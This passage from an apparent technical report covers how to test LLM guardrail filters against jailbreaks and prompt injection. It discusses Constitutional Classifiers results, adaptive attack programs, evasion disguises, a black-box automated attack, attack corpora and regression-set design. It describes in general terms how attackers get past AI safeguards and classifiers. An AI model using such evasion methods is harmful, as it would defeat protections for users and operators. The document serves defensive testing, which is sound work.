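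The final version has two stages. A small detector, called a probe, reads the model's internal activity while the model writes and takes almost no compute to run. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to make its decision. In the table, a jailbreak is high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

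| Version | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Requests refused | Computing cost, previous version = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous version | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier for prompt and response | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

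Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, and nobody found one that worked on all eight questions. The 3.5% cost is relative to the previous classifiers, not to the cost of running the model. The 0.05% refusal rate counts every refusal in a month of real traffic, including correct ones, so the false-positive rate can hardly be higher. At that rate, a service with a million requests a day would refuse about 500.

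One jailbreak is too few to give a precise rate. If the final version were no better than the previous one, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of producing one or none. The low count also depends on who is attacking. Participants in the official programme found no universal jailbreak in the version with two classifiers, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

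The disguises that attackers use to evade these classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 normally answered a set of difficult science questions with 74% accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 32% with one of these disguises and 49% with another.

In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a fully automated attack that succeeded against Constitutional Classifiers. The attacker only needed to see whether the system blocked each prompt. Hiding the filter's score from users may slow an attacker, but it won't prevent this kind of attack.

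These figures don't apply to a general filter at the cloud gateway, which has a much harder task. Constitutional Classifiers cover a few weapons topics, so they can learn in detail what forbidden content looks like. A gateway filter has to recognise attempts to misuse a model for any purpose, including an order to refund the wrong amount, which Anthropic's classifiers aren't designed to stop. Anthropic also controls the model, so it can read the model's internal activity, while a gateway filter receives only text.

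Operators can still borrow the idea of checking responses, which Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor both support. An attack that looks harmless in the prompt may become obvious in the answer. Operators should also test that a block stops the output. In the first Anthropic test, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

### What repeated attempts do to a small chance

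Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past all the defences, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is:

1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

For 300 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

| Attempts | 1% chance each | 0.1% chance each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
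| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |

If a filter cuts an attempt's chance of success to a tenth, the attacker needs ten times as many attempts for the same overall chance. That matters to someone typing prompts by hand but much less to someone using a program to send them.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same prompt 300 times to a filter that always gives it the same score, the verdict won't change. Small variations on one idea may all fail for the same reason. In an extreme case, if 1% of attackers have an idea that always works and the rest have none that ever works, only 1% will have succeeded after 300 attempts each.

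An attacker who learns from each failure can also do much better than the formula predicts. In the test of Data Sentinel, one of the twelve defences, nearly all of the attack program's early prompts failed. Partway through, it found a few that partly worked, then improved quickly. A 1% success rate at the start is therefore a poor guide to the chance of success on the three-hundredth attempt.

### How much a second layer adds

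A filter and a model's own refusals are two layers of defence. Suppose the filter misses 10% of attacks, and the model, tested without the filter, obeys 10% of them. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1% of attacks will succeed. The correct calculation is:

attack success rate = share the filter misses × share of those missed attacks that the model obeys

The model's overall rate of 10% doesn't give the second number. Out of 100 attacks, the filter misses ten and the model would obey ten, but these may or may not be the same ten:

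| How the failures overlap | Attacks that beat both, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| The model refuses every attack the filter misses | 0 |
| The failures are independent | 1 |
| The model obeys exactly the attacks the filter misses | 10 |

The combined rate can therefore be anything from 0% to 10%. To measure it, a tester has to send the same attacks through both layers and count how many get past both.

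With old attacks, the filter's failures and the model's can be close to independent. In Unit 42's test, the model failed on about 11% of all the jailbreaks and about 10% of those that Platform 1's filter had missed.

An adaptive attacker revises failed prompts to find ones that beat both the filter and the model. With Gemini behind Model Armor, the program succeeded in 90% of scenarios, while the fixed attack had succeeded in only 28%. Nasr and colleagues also report that combining several filters didn't stop their attacks.

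A second layer adds most when it has different weaknesses from the first. In a sample of prompts that Sharma and colleagues took from their own test, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model alone, 2% with a check on prompts, and 0.5% with a check on responses as well. The prompt check let through about one in seven of the attacks that would have worked, and the response check let through a quarter of those. If the second check had also used only the prompt, it might have missed many of the same attacks as the first.

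Cunningham and colleagues found a similar benefit from their probe. Two text classifiers gave more similar scores than the probe and a text classifier did, and combining the probe with a classifier caught more attacks than combining the two classifiers. A bank that adds a second text filter at the gateway may therefore gain less than it expects, because both filters were probably trained on similar attacks. A check on the response or on the agent's proposed action uses different information.

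### Rate limits and account bans

Most of these attacks need many attempts, and failed attempts leave a record. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), the paper on the UK institute's automated attack, concludes that the attack is hard to stop within a single interaction but triggers many flags while the attacker is developing it. It recommends monitoring groups of requests as well as individual ones.

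A rate limit restricts how many prompts someone can send in a given time. The cloud provider's quota is no substitute, because a whole project shares it and it is too large to stop a short attack. Model Armor's default quota is 1,200 queries a minute. Successful attacks on Gemini behind Model Armor took a median of 22 attempts, which that quota would allow in about one second. Even if the bank limits each customer to ten prompts a minute, 22 attempts take just over two minutes. A rate limit is more useful against attacks that need thousands of attempts.

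Counting flagged prompts over a longer period works better. Suppose the bank suspends an account after five flagged prompts, each of the attacker's attempts has a 1% chance of success, and the filter flags every failure. One account then gives the attacker about a 5% chance of success. To reach 95%, the attacker needs about 300 attempts, which takes 60 accounts. Opening that many accounts is hard if each requires proof of identity, but easy if an email address is enough.

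The calculation assumes that every failed attempt raises a flag. If the filter passes a prompt and the model refuses it, a count of flags alone will miss that attempt. The bank should also count the model's refusals where it can identify them.

Bans also affect harmless customers. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, a customer who sends 100 a month has about a 0.3% chance of five or more false alarms. Among 100,000 such customers, the bank would suspend about 340 a month. The same people also tend to get repeated false alarms, such as those who paste in code or write in a language the filter handles badly. It would be fairer to have a person review the flagged prompts before the bank closes an account, or to switch off the assistant's riskier tools in the meantime.

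None of this helps much if the attacker practises elsewhere. Anyone can rent the same guardrail service from the cloud provider, test prompts against it and send the bank only one that works. The provider could look for accounts with an unusual number of flagged prompts, but honest security testers produce the same pattern. An attacker can also practise on a different filter. When Hackett and colleagues used an open classifier to guide one group of their alterations, the highest evasion rate for injections against Prompt Shields rose from 70% to 73%.

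Someone who plants an indirect injection may have no account to ban. The injected text arrives in an email or a web page, and the flagged request comes from the customer or employee who asked the assistant to read it. Banning that user would punish the victim, so the bank should record where the flagged text came from and block that source instead.

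## What can a collection of attack prompts tell about a filter?

Few operators can recruit hundreds of people to attack their filter, so most test it on an attack corpus, a collection of attack prompts that someone else gathered and labelled. Calculating a detection rate this way is easy, but interpreting it requires knowing what the labels mean and whether the filter's maker trained the filter on the same prompts.

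### Ten public corpora

Except for JailbreakBench, the sizes below are the numbers of prompts that Fomin (2026) used in *When Benchmarks Lie*. The JailbreakBench count comes from Young (2025), *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Several of the full collections are larger.

| Corpus | Origin | Size | Kind of prompt | What the "malicious" label means | Harmless prompts |
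|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Research paper, 2023 | 520 | Plain harmful requests | The request is harmful | None |
| HarmBench | Research benchmark, 2024 | 400 | Harmful requests, some with added context | The request is harmful | None |
| JailbreakBench | Research benchmark, 2024 | 200 | Plain requests; jailbreaks available separately | The request is harmful | 50% |
| WildJailbreak | Allen AI, a research institute, 2024 | 2,210 | Jailbreaks, often role-play | A disguised request is harmful | 10% |
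| BIPIA | Microsoft | 15,000 | Indirect injections in emails, code and tables | The text contains a planted instruction | 5% |
| InjecAgent | Research benchmark, 2024 | 1,054 | Indirect injections in tool results | The tool result contains a planted instruction | None |
| LLMail-Inject | Microsoft's public contest | 9,998 | Indirect injections in emails | A contestant submitted the email as an attack | None |
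| deepset | The company deepset, 2023 | 546 | Direct injections | The prompt tries to override instructions | 63% |
| Gandalf | The security company Lakera | 114 | Attempts to extract a password | The writer is after the password | None |
| safeguard | A user of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, 2024 | 8,236 | Prompts that manipulate the model's context | The prompt is an injection | 70% |

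Seven of the ten collections contain few or no harmless prompts. They can show how many attacks a filter misses but not how often it raises a false alarm, so testers have to find harmless prompts elsewhere.

Researchers also disagree about what some corpora contain. Fomin classes AdvBench prompts as direct harmful requests, while *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) describes them as jailbreak-style. Fomin treats LLMail-Inject as indirect injection, while Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, list it under extraction of information. Detection rates for "jailbreaks" in two papers can therefore cover different kinds of prompts.

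An email can be labelled an attack in LLMail-Inject even if it failed. Contestants sent emails to a simulated assistant with defences, and the organisers recorded how far each attempt got, such as whether the assistant retrieved the email or called a tool. According to *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026), only 0.8% of submissions in the first phase and 0.3% in the second fully succeeded. A filter should still flag failed attacks, but its evasion rate on this corpus is weak evidence of how many of the missed emails would do damage.

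### Harmful requests that contain no attack

The most common mismatch between a corpus and a filter involves AdvBench and HarmBench. Most of their prompts plainly ask for something harmful, without trying to override instructions or trick the model. Bedrock Guardrails leaves such requests to its harmful-content filters. If an operator turns on only the prompt-attack filter and it lets nearly all of AdvBench through, it may be working as specified.

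Fomin's results show how much a filter's detection rate can depend on the prompts used to test it. ProtectAI's open classifier, which looks for prompt injections, flagged none of the plain requests in AdvBench and HarmBench but 74% of the prompts in two jailbreak collections. Meta's Llama Guard 3, a harmful-content filter, flagged 97% of the plain requests but only 29% of the jailbreaks. These results don't show that either filter is better than the other.

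Pooling several corpora hides the problem. AdvBench, HarmBench and InjecAgent together contain 1,974 prompts, all labelled malicious. A prompt-attack filter that caught every injection in InjecAgent and passed every plain harmful request in the other two would have a detection rate of 53%, even though it made no mistakes at the task it was designed for.

The same mismatch can lead researchers to the wrong explanation. Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026), in *GuardNet*, found that ProtectAI's classifier had a perfect F1 score on 50 prompts that a language model had written for them, but a score of zero on JailbreakBench. They concluded that it had memorised public attacks and couldn't recognise newer ones. But they used JailbreakBench's plain requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, and not its jailbreaks. A classifier that looks for injections has no reason to flag a plain request,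 so the zero isn't evidence of memorisation. (Neves and colleagues mostly work for a company that is developing a competing filter.)

A tester can avoid this by reading a few dozen prompts from each corpus and asking which of the provider's filters should catch them. Harmful requests are still worth including in a test of the whole guardrail, as long as the tester reports their results separately.

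### Training on all but one dataset

Even when the labels fit, a filter can do well on a corpus because it was trained on similar prompts. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much this inflates test results.

He used the area under the ROC curve, or AUC, which measures how well a classifier ranks prompts regardless of its threshold. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

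The ten invented prompts from the beginning of this report form 25 pairs of one attack and one harmless prompt. The three highest-scoring attacks beat all five harmless prompts, which makes 15 pairs. The override attempt inside a polite story beats four, and the attack in an unfamiliar form beats two:

AUC = (15 + 4 + 2) ÷ 25 = 0.84

Fomin's experiment went as follows:

1. He combined 18 public datasets into about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. He merged Gandalf into Mosscap, a much larger password collection from Lakera, which left 17 datasets.
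2. He ran each sample through Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, and recorded the numbers inside the model at the end of the user's message.
3. He trained a simple classifier to tell malicious samples from harmless ones using those numbers, leaving out one dataset entirely.
4. He tested the classifier on the missing dataset, then repeated the process for each of the others.

He compared this "leave-one-dataset-out" test with the usual method, which mixes all the samples, splits them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. With the usual method, the classifier trains on samples from every dataset, and its AUC was 0.996. When it was trained without any samples from the test dataset, its AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%.

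The loss varied widely between datasets. In the table, Enron contains ordinary business emails, and Jayavibhav and Qualifire each mix attacks with harmless prompts.

| Dataset | Accuracy after training on the same dataset | Accuracy with the dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
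| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |

(The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little.)

Fomin repeated the test on three other models, and the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A good result on one model did not predict a good result on another. With InjecAgent left out, the classifier for Llama caught 99% of the InjecAgent attacks, while the one for a small Qwen model caught none.

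Leaving one dataset out of training can still be too easy a test, because a similar one may remain. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other closely. The classifier caught 71% of their prompts when Fomin left out each in turn, and 45% when he left out both.

A customer can't run this test on a guardrail service because it requires retraining the filter, but they can compare the service's results on two corpora that contain the same kind of attack. Fomin's classifier caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench, so either figure alone would have been a poor estimate of how it handles harmful requests. Customers also can't compute the AUC for services that return only a verdict, which is one reason Kang and colleagues didn't use score-based measures.

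### How a filter learns a dataset's style

The datasets in Fomin's collection are easy to tell apart. He trained a second classifier to identify which dataset each sample came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A classifier can label every prompt in those 11 correctly by recognising the dataset, even if it hasn't learned what makes a prompt an attack.

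Mosscap is the clearest case. Fomin put the same system prompt, containing a secret password, in front of each of its roughly 10,000 samples, so a classifier could label them all correctly by recognising that prompt, regardless of what the user wrote. Email formatting may be another clue. With Enron left out, most of the emails in the training data contain attacks, which may be why the classifier then flagged 17% of Enron's ordinary emails. A bank whose filter had learned to associate email formatting with attacks would get false alarms on its customers' emails.

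To look for such shortcuts, Fomin split the model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The classifier gives every feature a weight. He compared the weight of each feature after training on all the datasets with its weight after leaving one out:

retention = smallest value, over all datasets, of (weight with that dataset left out ÷ weight with all datasets)

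A feature that detects a real sign of an attack should keep most of its weight whichever dataset is left out. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was left out. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if it kept less than half, and found 14 shortcuts among the 50 most important features for Llama and 22 among the top 50 for Google's Gemma. These counts depend heavily on the cut-off, and Llama's ranges from 7 to 28.

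These shortcuts don't fully explain the fall in AUC. Removing the 14 features changed the result by only 0.1 percentage points, because the classifier could use other features instead. Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its training sources, and none closed the gap.

Some detectors do transfer well. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) trained a detector, DeFuse, to find one family of injections in Enron emails. DeFuse caught every attack in four other collections, including Wikipedia articles and government reports, with false-positive rates between 3.6% and 8.5%, near the 5% target. But this test changed the documents around the attacks, which is a milder distribution shift than a new kind of attack.

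### Off-the-shelf detectors on the same data

Fomin ran several existing detectors on his collection. The table compares them with his own classifier, which he tested with each dataset left out.

| Detector | Harmful requests caught | Jailbreaks caught | Indirect injections caught | Password attacks caught | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |
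| Llama Guard 3 | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3.1, asked for a verdict | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
| deepset v2 | 99.8% | 96.6% | Over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Fomin's classifier | 69.7% | 71.2% | 66.7% | 79.2% | 6.8% |

The detector from deepset flags nearly every prompt, including 82% of the harmless ones, so it catches nearly all the attacks. The three scores of 100% on password attacks are also less impressive than they look, because those samples all begin with the same system prompt, and a detector that reacts to that prompt will flag every one.

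Fomin's classifier has a higher false-positive rate than most of the others, so he also compared the classifiers at equal rates. At Llama Guard's rate of 3.0%, his classifier caught 60% of indirect injections, more than twice as many as Llama Guard. At Prompt Guard's rate of 0.4%, it caught 21%, while Prompt Guard caught 37%. Fomin claims in the introduction that his classifier beats Prompt Guard on indirect attacks at equal false-positive rates, but these figures contradict that. The comparison at 0.4% matters more for an operator with heavy traffic.

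The best threshold for Fomin's classifier also varied by dataset, from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on Jayavibhav. A threshold that an operator chooses using a public corpus may therefore work badly on the application's own traffic.

### Contamination

Contamination happens when a filter's training data includes prompts later used to test it. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers need thousands of labelled attacks and the public corpora are the obvious place to get them. *CAPTURE* (2025) reports that the open detector InjecGuard was trained on 12 public attack datasets and 14 harmless ones. Because InjecGuard's makers published the list, a tester can avoid those datasets. AWS, Microsoft and Google don't publish the training data for their filters, so a customer can't tell whether a filter scores high on a public corpus because it can detect attacks it hasn't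 seen or because it was trained on those prompts.

Young looked for signs of contamination in ten open filters. He tested them on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones, many of which disguised a harmful request as business or research. Qwen3Guard, a filter from Alibaba, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones.

The mixture of prompts accounts for some of the differences he found. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones, so a filter that flags very little would score much better on the public set. Young's totals make it possible to work out approximate detection rates for the harmful prompts alone:

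| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Detection rate, public prompts | Detection rate, new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Llama Guard's apparent loss of 26 percentage points almost disappears. Qwen3Guard's loss remains, but contamination is only one possible reason. Young wrote the new attacks himself and chose disguises he expected to work, so they may be harder to detect. He acknowledges he can't prove contamination.

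Choosing a threshold on the test prompts has a similar effect to training on them. Neves and colleagues raised their filter's F1 score from 0.77 to 0.92 by adjusting its threshold on the same 50 prompts they used to measure it. On JailbreakBench, the filter scored 0.71 even with the best threshold for that benchmark, and it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.67.

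Researchers have methods for detecting contamination, but they are of little use to customers. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that further training can hide the evidence, at least in models built for reasoning. A customer who sees only the filter's verdicts has even less evidence to examine. *M-GATE* (2026), a paper on a translation benchmark, lists ways to prevent contamination, such as keeping the test prompts private or asking providers to guarantee that they haven't trained on them. The benchmark's developers publish only examples that aren't in the test.

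Unpublished prompts are the more practical option for an operator. Testing still sends them to the provider's service, so the operator should check whether its contract allows the provider to keep them or train on them.

Public corpora are still useful because they allow comparisons with earlier work and reduce the risk that a test covers only the attacks its author thought of. A low detection rate is also more informative than a high one, because contamination could explain a high rate but not a filter's failure to detect well-known attacks of a kind it is supposed to catch.

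### Harmless prompts that look like attacks

A customer who asks the bank's assistant to forget the last question uses some of the same words as an attacker. Ordinary harmless prompts rarely contain such words, so a test with those prompts may not reveal that a filter relies on them. Researchers have therefore built sets of harmless prompts that contain these words.

The best known is NotInject, from *InjecGuard* (2024). The paper ranked words by frequency in a collection of injections and in a collection of harmless prompts, then picked out those that ranked much higher among the injections. After removing unsuitable words, it used the rest as trigger words and had a language model write harmless sentences around them. The set has 339 sentences, divided equally between those with one, two and three trigger words, and any sentence a filter flags is a false alarm.

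*Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports these false-positive rates:

| Filter | One trigger word | Two trigger words | Three trigger words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | Not listed here | 10.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each of the four filters was tested on only 113 sentences per group, so Granite Guardian's 10.6% is 12 false alarms and WildGuard's 2.7% is three. The increase with the number of trigger words suggests that the words themselves, not the sentence's meaning, raise the score. LLaDA-Guard is the paper's own filter.

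A filter that rarely flags anything will do well on NotInject, even if it misses many harmful prompts. Google's ShieldGemma also flagged none of the NotInject sentences, but in Young's test its two versions caught only 32% and 45% of harmful prompts. A tester should always report the detection rate alongside the NotInject result.

NotInject may also be too easy. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) points out that a language model wrote NotInject's sentences around a list of words, which is not how people write. PIDS-Bench's own test adds real prompts about security and related subjects from public collections, and the detectors wrongly blocked prompts from both sources. CAPTURE places trigger words in harmless requests within six subject areas. For the bank, questions about fraud, passwords and suspicious emails are probably the most useful harmless prompts, because customers ask them and they share vocabulary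 with attacks.

Since NotInject is public, developers can train on it too. A provider could remove the false alarms on NotInject's 339 sentences without making the filter less likely to flag similar sentences from customers.

### When nobody may read the traffic

The most direct way to measure a filter is to have people label a random sample of real traffic and compare their labels with the filter's verdicts. Contracts and privacy rules often forbid this. Some AI services keep no record of prompts, and others let software process them but don't let staff read them.

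Without labels, you can learn very little about a filter from the number of prompts it flags. If the bank's filter flags 1,000 prompts a day, they could be 1,000 attacks, 1,000 false alarms or any mixture. Customer complaints will reveal some of the false alarms, but attackers who get past the filter have no reason to report it.

Faulkner and colleagues at Microsoft tried to estimate whether each verdict is correct without anyone reading the prompt. They first tested three open filters on 13 public datasets, including many from the table of corpora above. The figures are averages that weight every dataset equally.

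| Filter | Accuracy | Evasion rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 58% | 59% | 10% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 68% | 46% | 7% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard 20B | 69% | 49% | 6% |

All three missed around half of the items labeled "flag". The mismatch between labels and filters may again explain part of this, since the datasets range from plain harmful requests to injections in tool results, and Faulkner and colleagues reduced all the labels to "flag" or "don't flag".

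They then gave a second model the prompt and the filter's verdict and asked whether the verdict was correct. The second model learned only from the other 12 datasets, as in Fomin's test. The best version, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with ten worked examples, judged 84% of Granite Guardian's verdicts correctly, compared with 58% for simply assuming that every verdict was right. For the two stronger filters, the best results were 79% and 83%.

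Judging whether a yes-or-no verdict is correct is equivalent to giving a second verdict. An operator could get the same accuracy by reversing the filter's verdict whenever GPT-5.4's verdict differed, or by using GPT-5.4 as the filter. The advantage of using two stages is that a cheaper second model can pick out the doubtful verdicts and send only those to a more expensive one.

Faulkner and colleagues tested this with smaller models that estimate how likely each verdict is to be correct. They kept only the verdicts with the highest estimates. When they allowed 10% of the kept verdicts to be wrong, the best model for each filter let them keep between 24% and 36% of all verdicts. That leaves at least 64% for another check. These shares might be very different in real use, where attacks are much rarer than in these datasets.

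The probabilities are much less useful for measuring a filter's overall accuracy. Even for the best combination of model and filter, the stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by an average of about 21 percentage points on a new dataset. An average confidence of 85% could therefore mean an actual accuracy of 64%. Faulkner and colleagues recommend the method for ranking verdicts, not for estimating accuracy.

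Some privacy rules forbid even a model from reading the prompts. For these cases, the researchers removed personal information, converted each prompt into a long string of ones and zeros that reflects its general meaning, and added random noise to make the text hard to recover. At the same 10% error rate, they could keep 14% of GPT-OSS-Safeguard's verdicts and less than 2% of the other two filters' verdicts.

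An operator who can't inspect traffic can still send prompts with known labels through the live filter at regular intervals. This measures only how the filter handles those prompts, not customers' messages, but it can reveal when the provider has changed the filter.

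## What belongs in a fixed regression set, and how is it run?

A regression set is a fixed set of attack and harmless prompts that an operator reruns after each change. It shows whether the filter still handles those prompts as it did before. If the bank's filter flagged 360 of 500 attacks in March and the same 360 in June, its detection of those attacks hasn't declined. But it may not catch 72% of the attacks that arrive in June, because attackers don't choose their prompts from the regression set.

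Developers of web application firewalls have tested in this way for years. These firewalls check requests sent to a website and block the ones that look like attacks, such as SQL injection. The Core Rule Set (CRS) is a free set of firewall rules from OWASP, a software security foundation. Since version 3.0, the project has required tests for new rules and most changes to old ones, according to OWASP CRS (2017). Each test pairs a request with the response or log entry it should produce, and the test program lists every test that fails.

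Bullut (2025), in *Request For Guides on Testing ModSecurity C.R.S. Deployment Effectiveness*, asked the C.R.S. project how to check an installation. The developer Andrew Howe answered that if 99% of the tests pass, the deployment is probably correct. Many failures would suggest a wrong setting or a fault in the firewall engine. A firewall that passes 99% of the tests may still miss far more than 1% of new attacks, because contributors write each test for an attack that a rule already covers.

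The guardrail filters themselves, however, differ from firewall rules. A CRS rule is a numbered, readable pattern, so a developer can see why it no longer matches and correct it. The bank gets a verdict or a score from a model it can't inspect. A CRS user can also keep the same rules indefinitely, while AWS and Google may change the models behind a fixed version number. CRS developers expect nearly every test to pass, but guardrail services miss many known attacks even when they work as intended.

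Each run of the bank therefore has to compare each new verdict with both the correct label and the previous verdict. A regression is a prompt that the filter used to get right and now gets wrong. An attack that the filter missed before and still misses is a known weakness, which should be recorded but is no reason to stop a release.

### The 1,500 prompts

The bank's set has 500 attacks in five groups of 100:

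| Group | Kind of attack | Where it enters | Language | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English jailbreaks | Jailbreak | Customer's message | English | Under 1,000 characters |
| English injections | Direct injection | Customer's message | English | Under 1,000 characters |
| Spanish injections | Direct injection | Customer's message | Spanish | Under 1,000 characters |
| Short documents | Indirect injection | Half in emails, half in tool results | English | About 5,000 characters |
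| Long documents | Indirect injection | Half in emails, half in tool results | English | 20,000 to 60,000 characters |

The English and Spanish injections differ only in language, and the short and long documents differ only in length. If the filter does much worse on the long documents, length is the likely cause, and the bank can check how the gateway splits them. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the attacks in one group may be harder.

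Another organisation would need other groups, depending on its languages and on how outsiders' text reaches its model. These five groups leave out attacks that take several messages. AWS recommends separate test suites for those, and for attacks that spread from one agent to another.

The 1,000 harmless prompts consist of 500 ordinary customer messages, 300 look-alikes and 200 documents. The look-alikes come from the bank's own work. One customer asks whether an email demanding a password is genuine, another asks the assistant to forget the last question, and in a letter the bank tells the reader to disregard the previous statement. OWASP CRS has similar tests. In an example from its *Contribution Guidelines*, a rule must not react to "ping pong tables", although "ping" is also a computer command.

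The 200 harmless documents are copies of the documents in the two attack groups, without the planted instructions. If the filter flags both versions of an email, it is probably reacting to the email's format or subject, as some classifiers in Fomin's experiments did. Flagging the attack version is then only weak evidence that the filter can detect planted instructions.

The set can reveal that a change has caused new false alarms, but 1,000 harmless prompts are too few to confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.01%.

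### Where the attacks come from

The bank can take attacks from public corpora, its own incident records, and prompts that staff and outside testers write. The filter's maker may have trained it on the public attacks, but that matters less here than when comparing products, because the regression set measures change in one filter. A group from a single source would depend heavily on one writer's habits, so the bank could limit each source to 30 of the 100 prompts in a group.

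It should also ask whether an attack works on any model. OWASP CRS's *False negatives false positives* (2025) quotes Dan Kegel, a project member, who would first ask whether any system is vulnerable to an attack that the firewall missed. If none is, he sees no reason for the rules to detect it.

If the bank fills its regression set with prompts that no model obeys, the set will favour whichever filter settings flag the most odd-looking text. Antivirus testing has had a similar problem. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016), published by AMTSO, an organisation that sets standards for antivirus tests, explains that some testers used simulated viruses, so antivirus companies had to make their products detect harmless files or lose marks.

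The bank can try each attack on a few models in a closed test account and record which models it works on. An attack that fails might still work on next year's model. According to OWASP CRS, developers often can't be certain whether an attack, or a similar one, could do harm, so the project aims its rules at general patterns. A reasonable compromise would be to cap attacks that have never worked at a tenth of each group.

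### Labels and near-duplicates

Two people should label each prompt separately, without seeing the filter's verdict. They need to know who sent the text and what the user asked the assistant to do. If they disagree, a third person decides. If they still can't agree on a prompt, it doesn't belong in the set, because nobody could say whether a changed verdict was an improvement.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) show how unreliable existing labels can be. They wanted general-purpose jailbreaks, which work with any harmful request, but kept only about 900 of the 2,674 supposed jailbreaks in a deduplicated public collection. More than 1,000 of the rejected prompts were single-purpose role-play scenarios.

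Piet and colleagues took nearly 20,000 harmless prompts from real conversations with a chatbot, but 54 of them turned out to be jailbreaks. Leaving those in could have greatly inflated the measured false-positive rate of a good detector. A detector with a true rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 20 of the harmless prompts. If it also flagged the 54 jailbreaks, a tester who trusted the labels would count 74 false alarms and calculate a rate of 0.37%. The researchers found the 54 by having a model answer every prompt and reading the 1,200 whose answers an automatic check marked as toxic. Jailbreaks that failed on that model may still be among the harmless prompts.

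Near-duplicate attacks can also exaggerate a change in the detection rate. Piet and colleagues made 3,000 of their jailbreaks from 76 templates, using each template about 40 times on average, with a different harmful request each time. This suited their aim of imitating popular jailbreaks that spread among users. In the bank's set, however, 40 attacks from one template would amount to a single test. If the filter stopped recognising that template, the group's detection rate could fall by 40 percentage points.

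A program can look for near-duplicates by dividing each prompt into overlapping sequences of five words and comparing every pair:

similarity = sequences found in both prompts ÷ sequences found in either prompt

Suppose one prompt has 40 sequences, another has 50, and they share 30. Together they have 60 different sequences, so their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. A person could read every pair above 0.5 and keep one prompt from each. For documents, the program should compare only the planted instructions, since two letters from the same bank share much of their text. The calculation misses paraphrases and translations, but a one-line description of the idea behind each attack helps reviewers find them.

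### Storage and access

*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, argues that test data needs the same upkeep as the code that customers use. The bank should therefore record every change to the set and who approved it. Each prompt should have a permanent ID, a label, a group, a source, a date and the name of the filter that should flag it.

Only the people who run the tests need to read the attacks. The results need even more protection, because they show which attacks get past the bank's filter. The bank should also keep the files away from coding assistants and internal search tools that use a language model, because these tools might follow the instructions planted in the files.

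### Testing the connection

The bank needs three separate tests to check whether the filter is connected, whether its verdicts are correct, and whether attacks succeed against the whole system. The connection test resembles a common check of antivirus software that uses the EICAR file, a harmless 68-character program that most antivirus products treat as a virus. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* (2006) compares testing with a real virus to setting fire to an office dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works.

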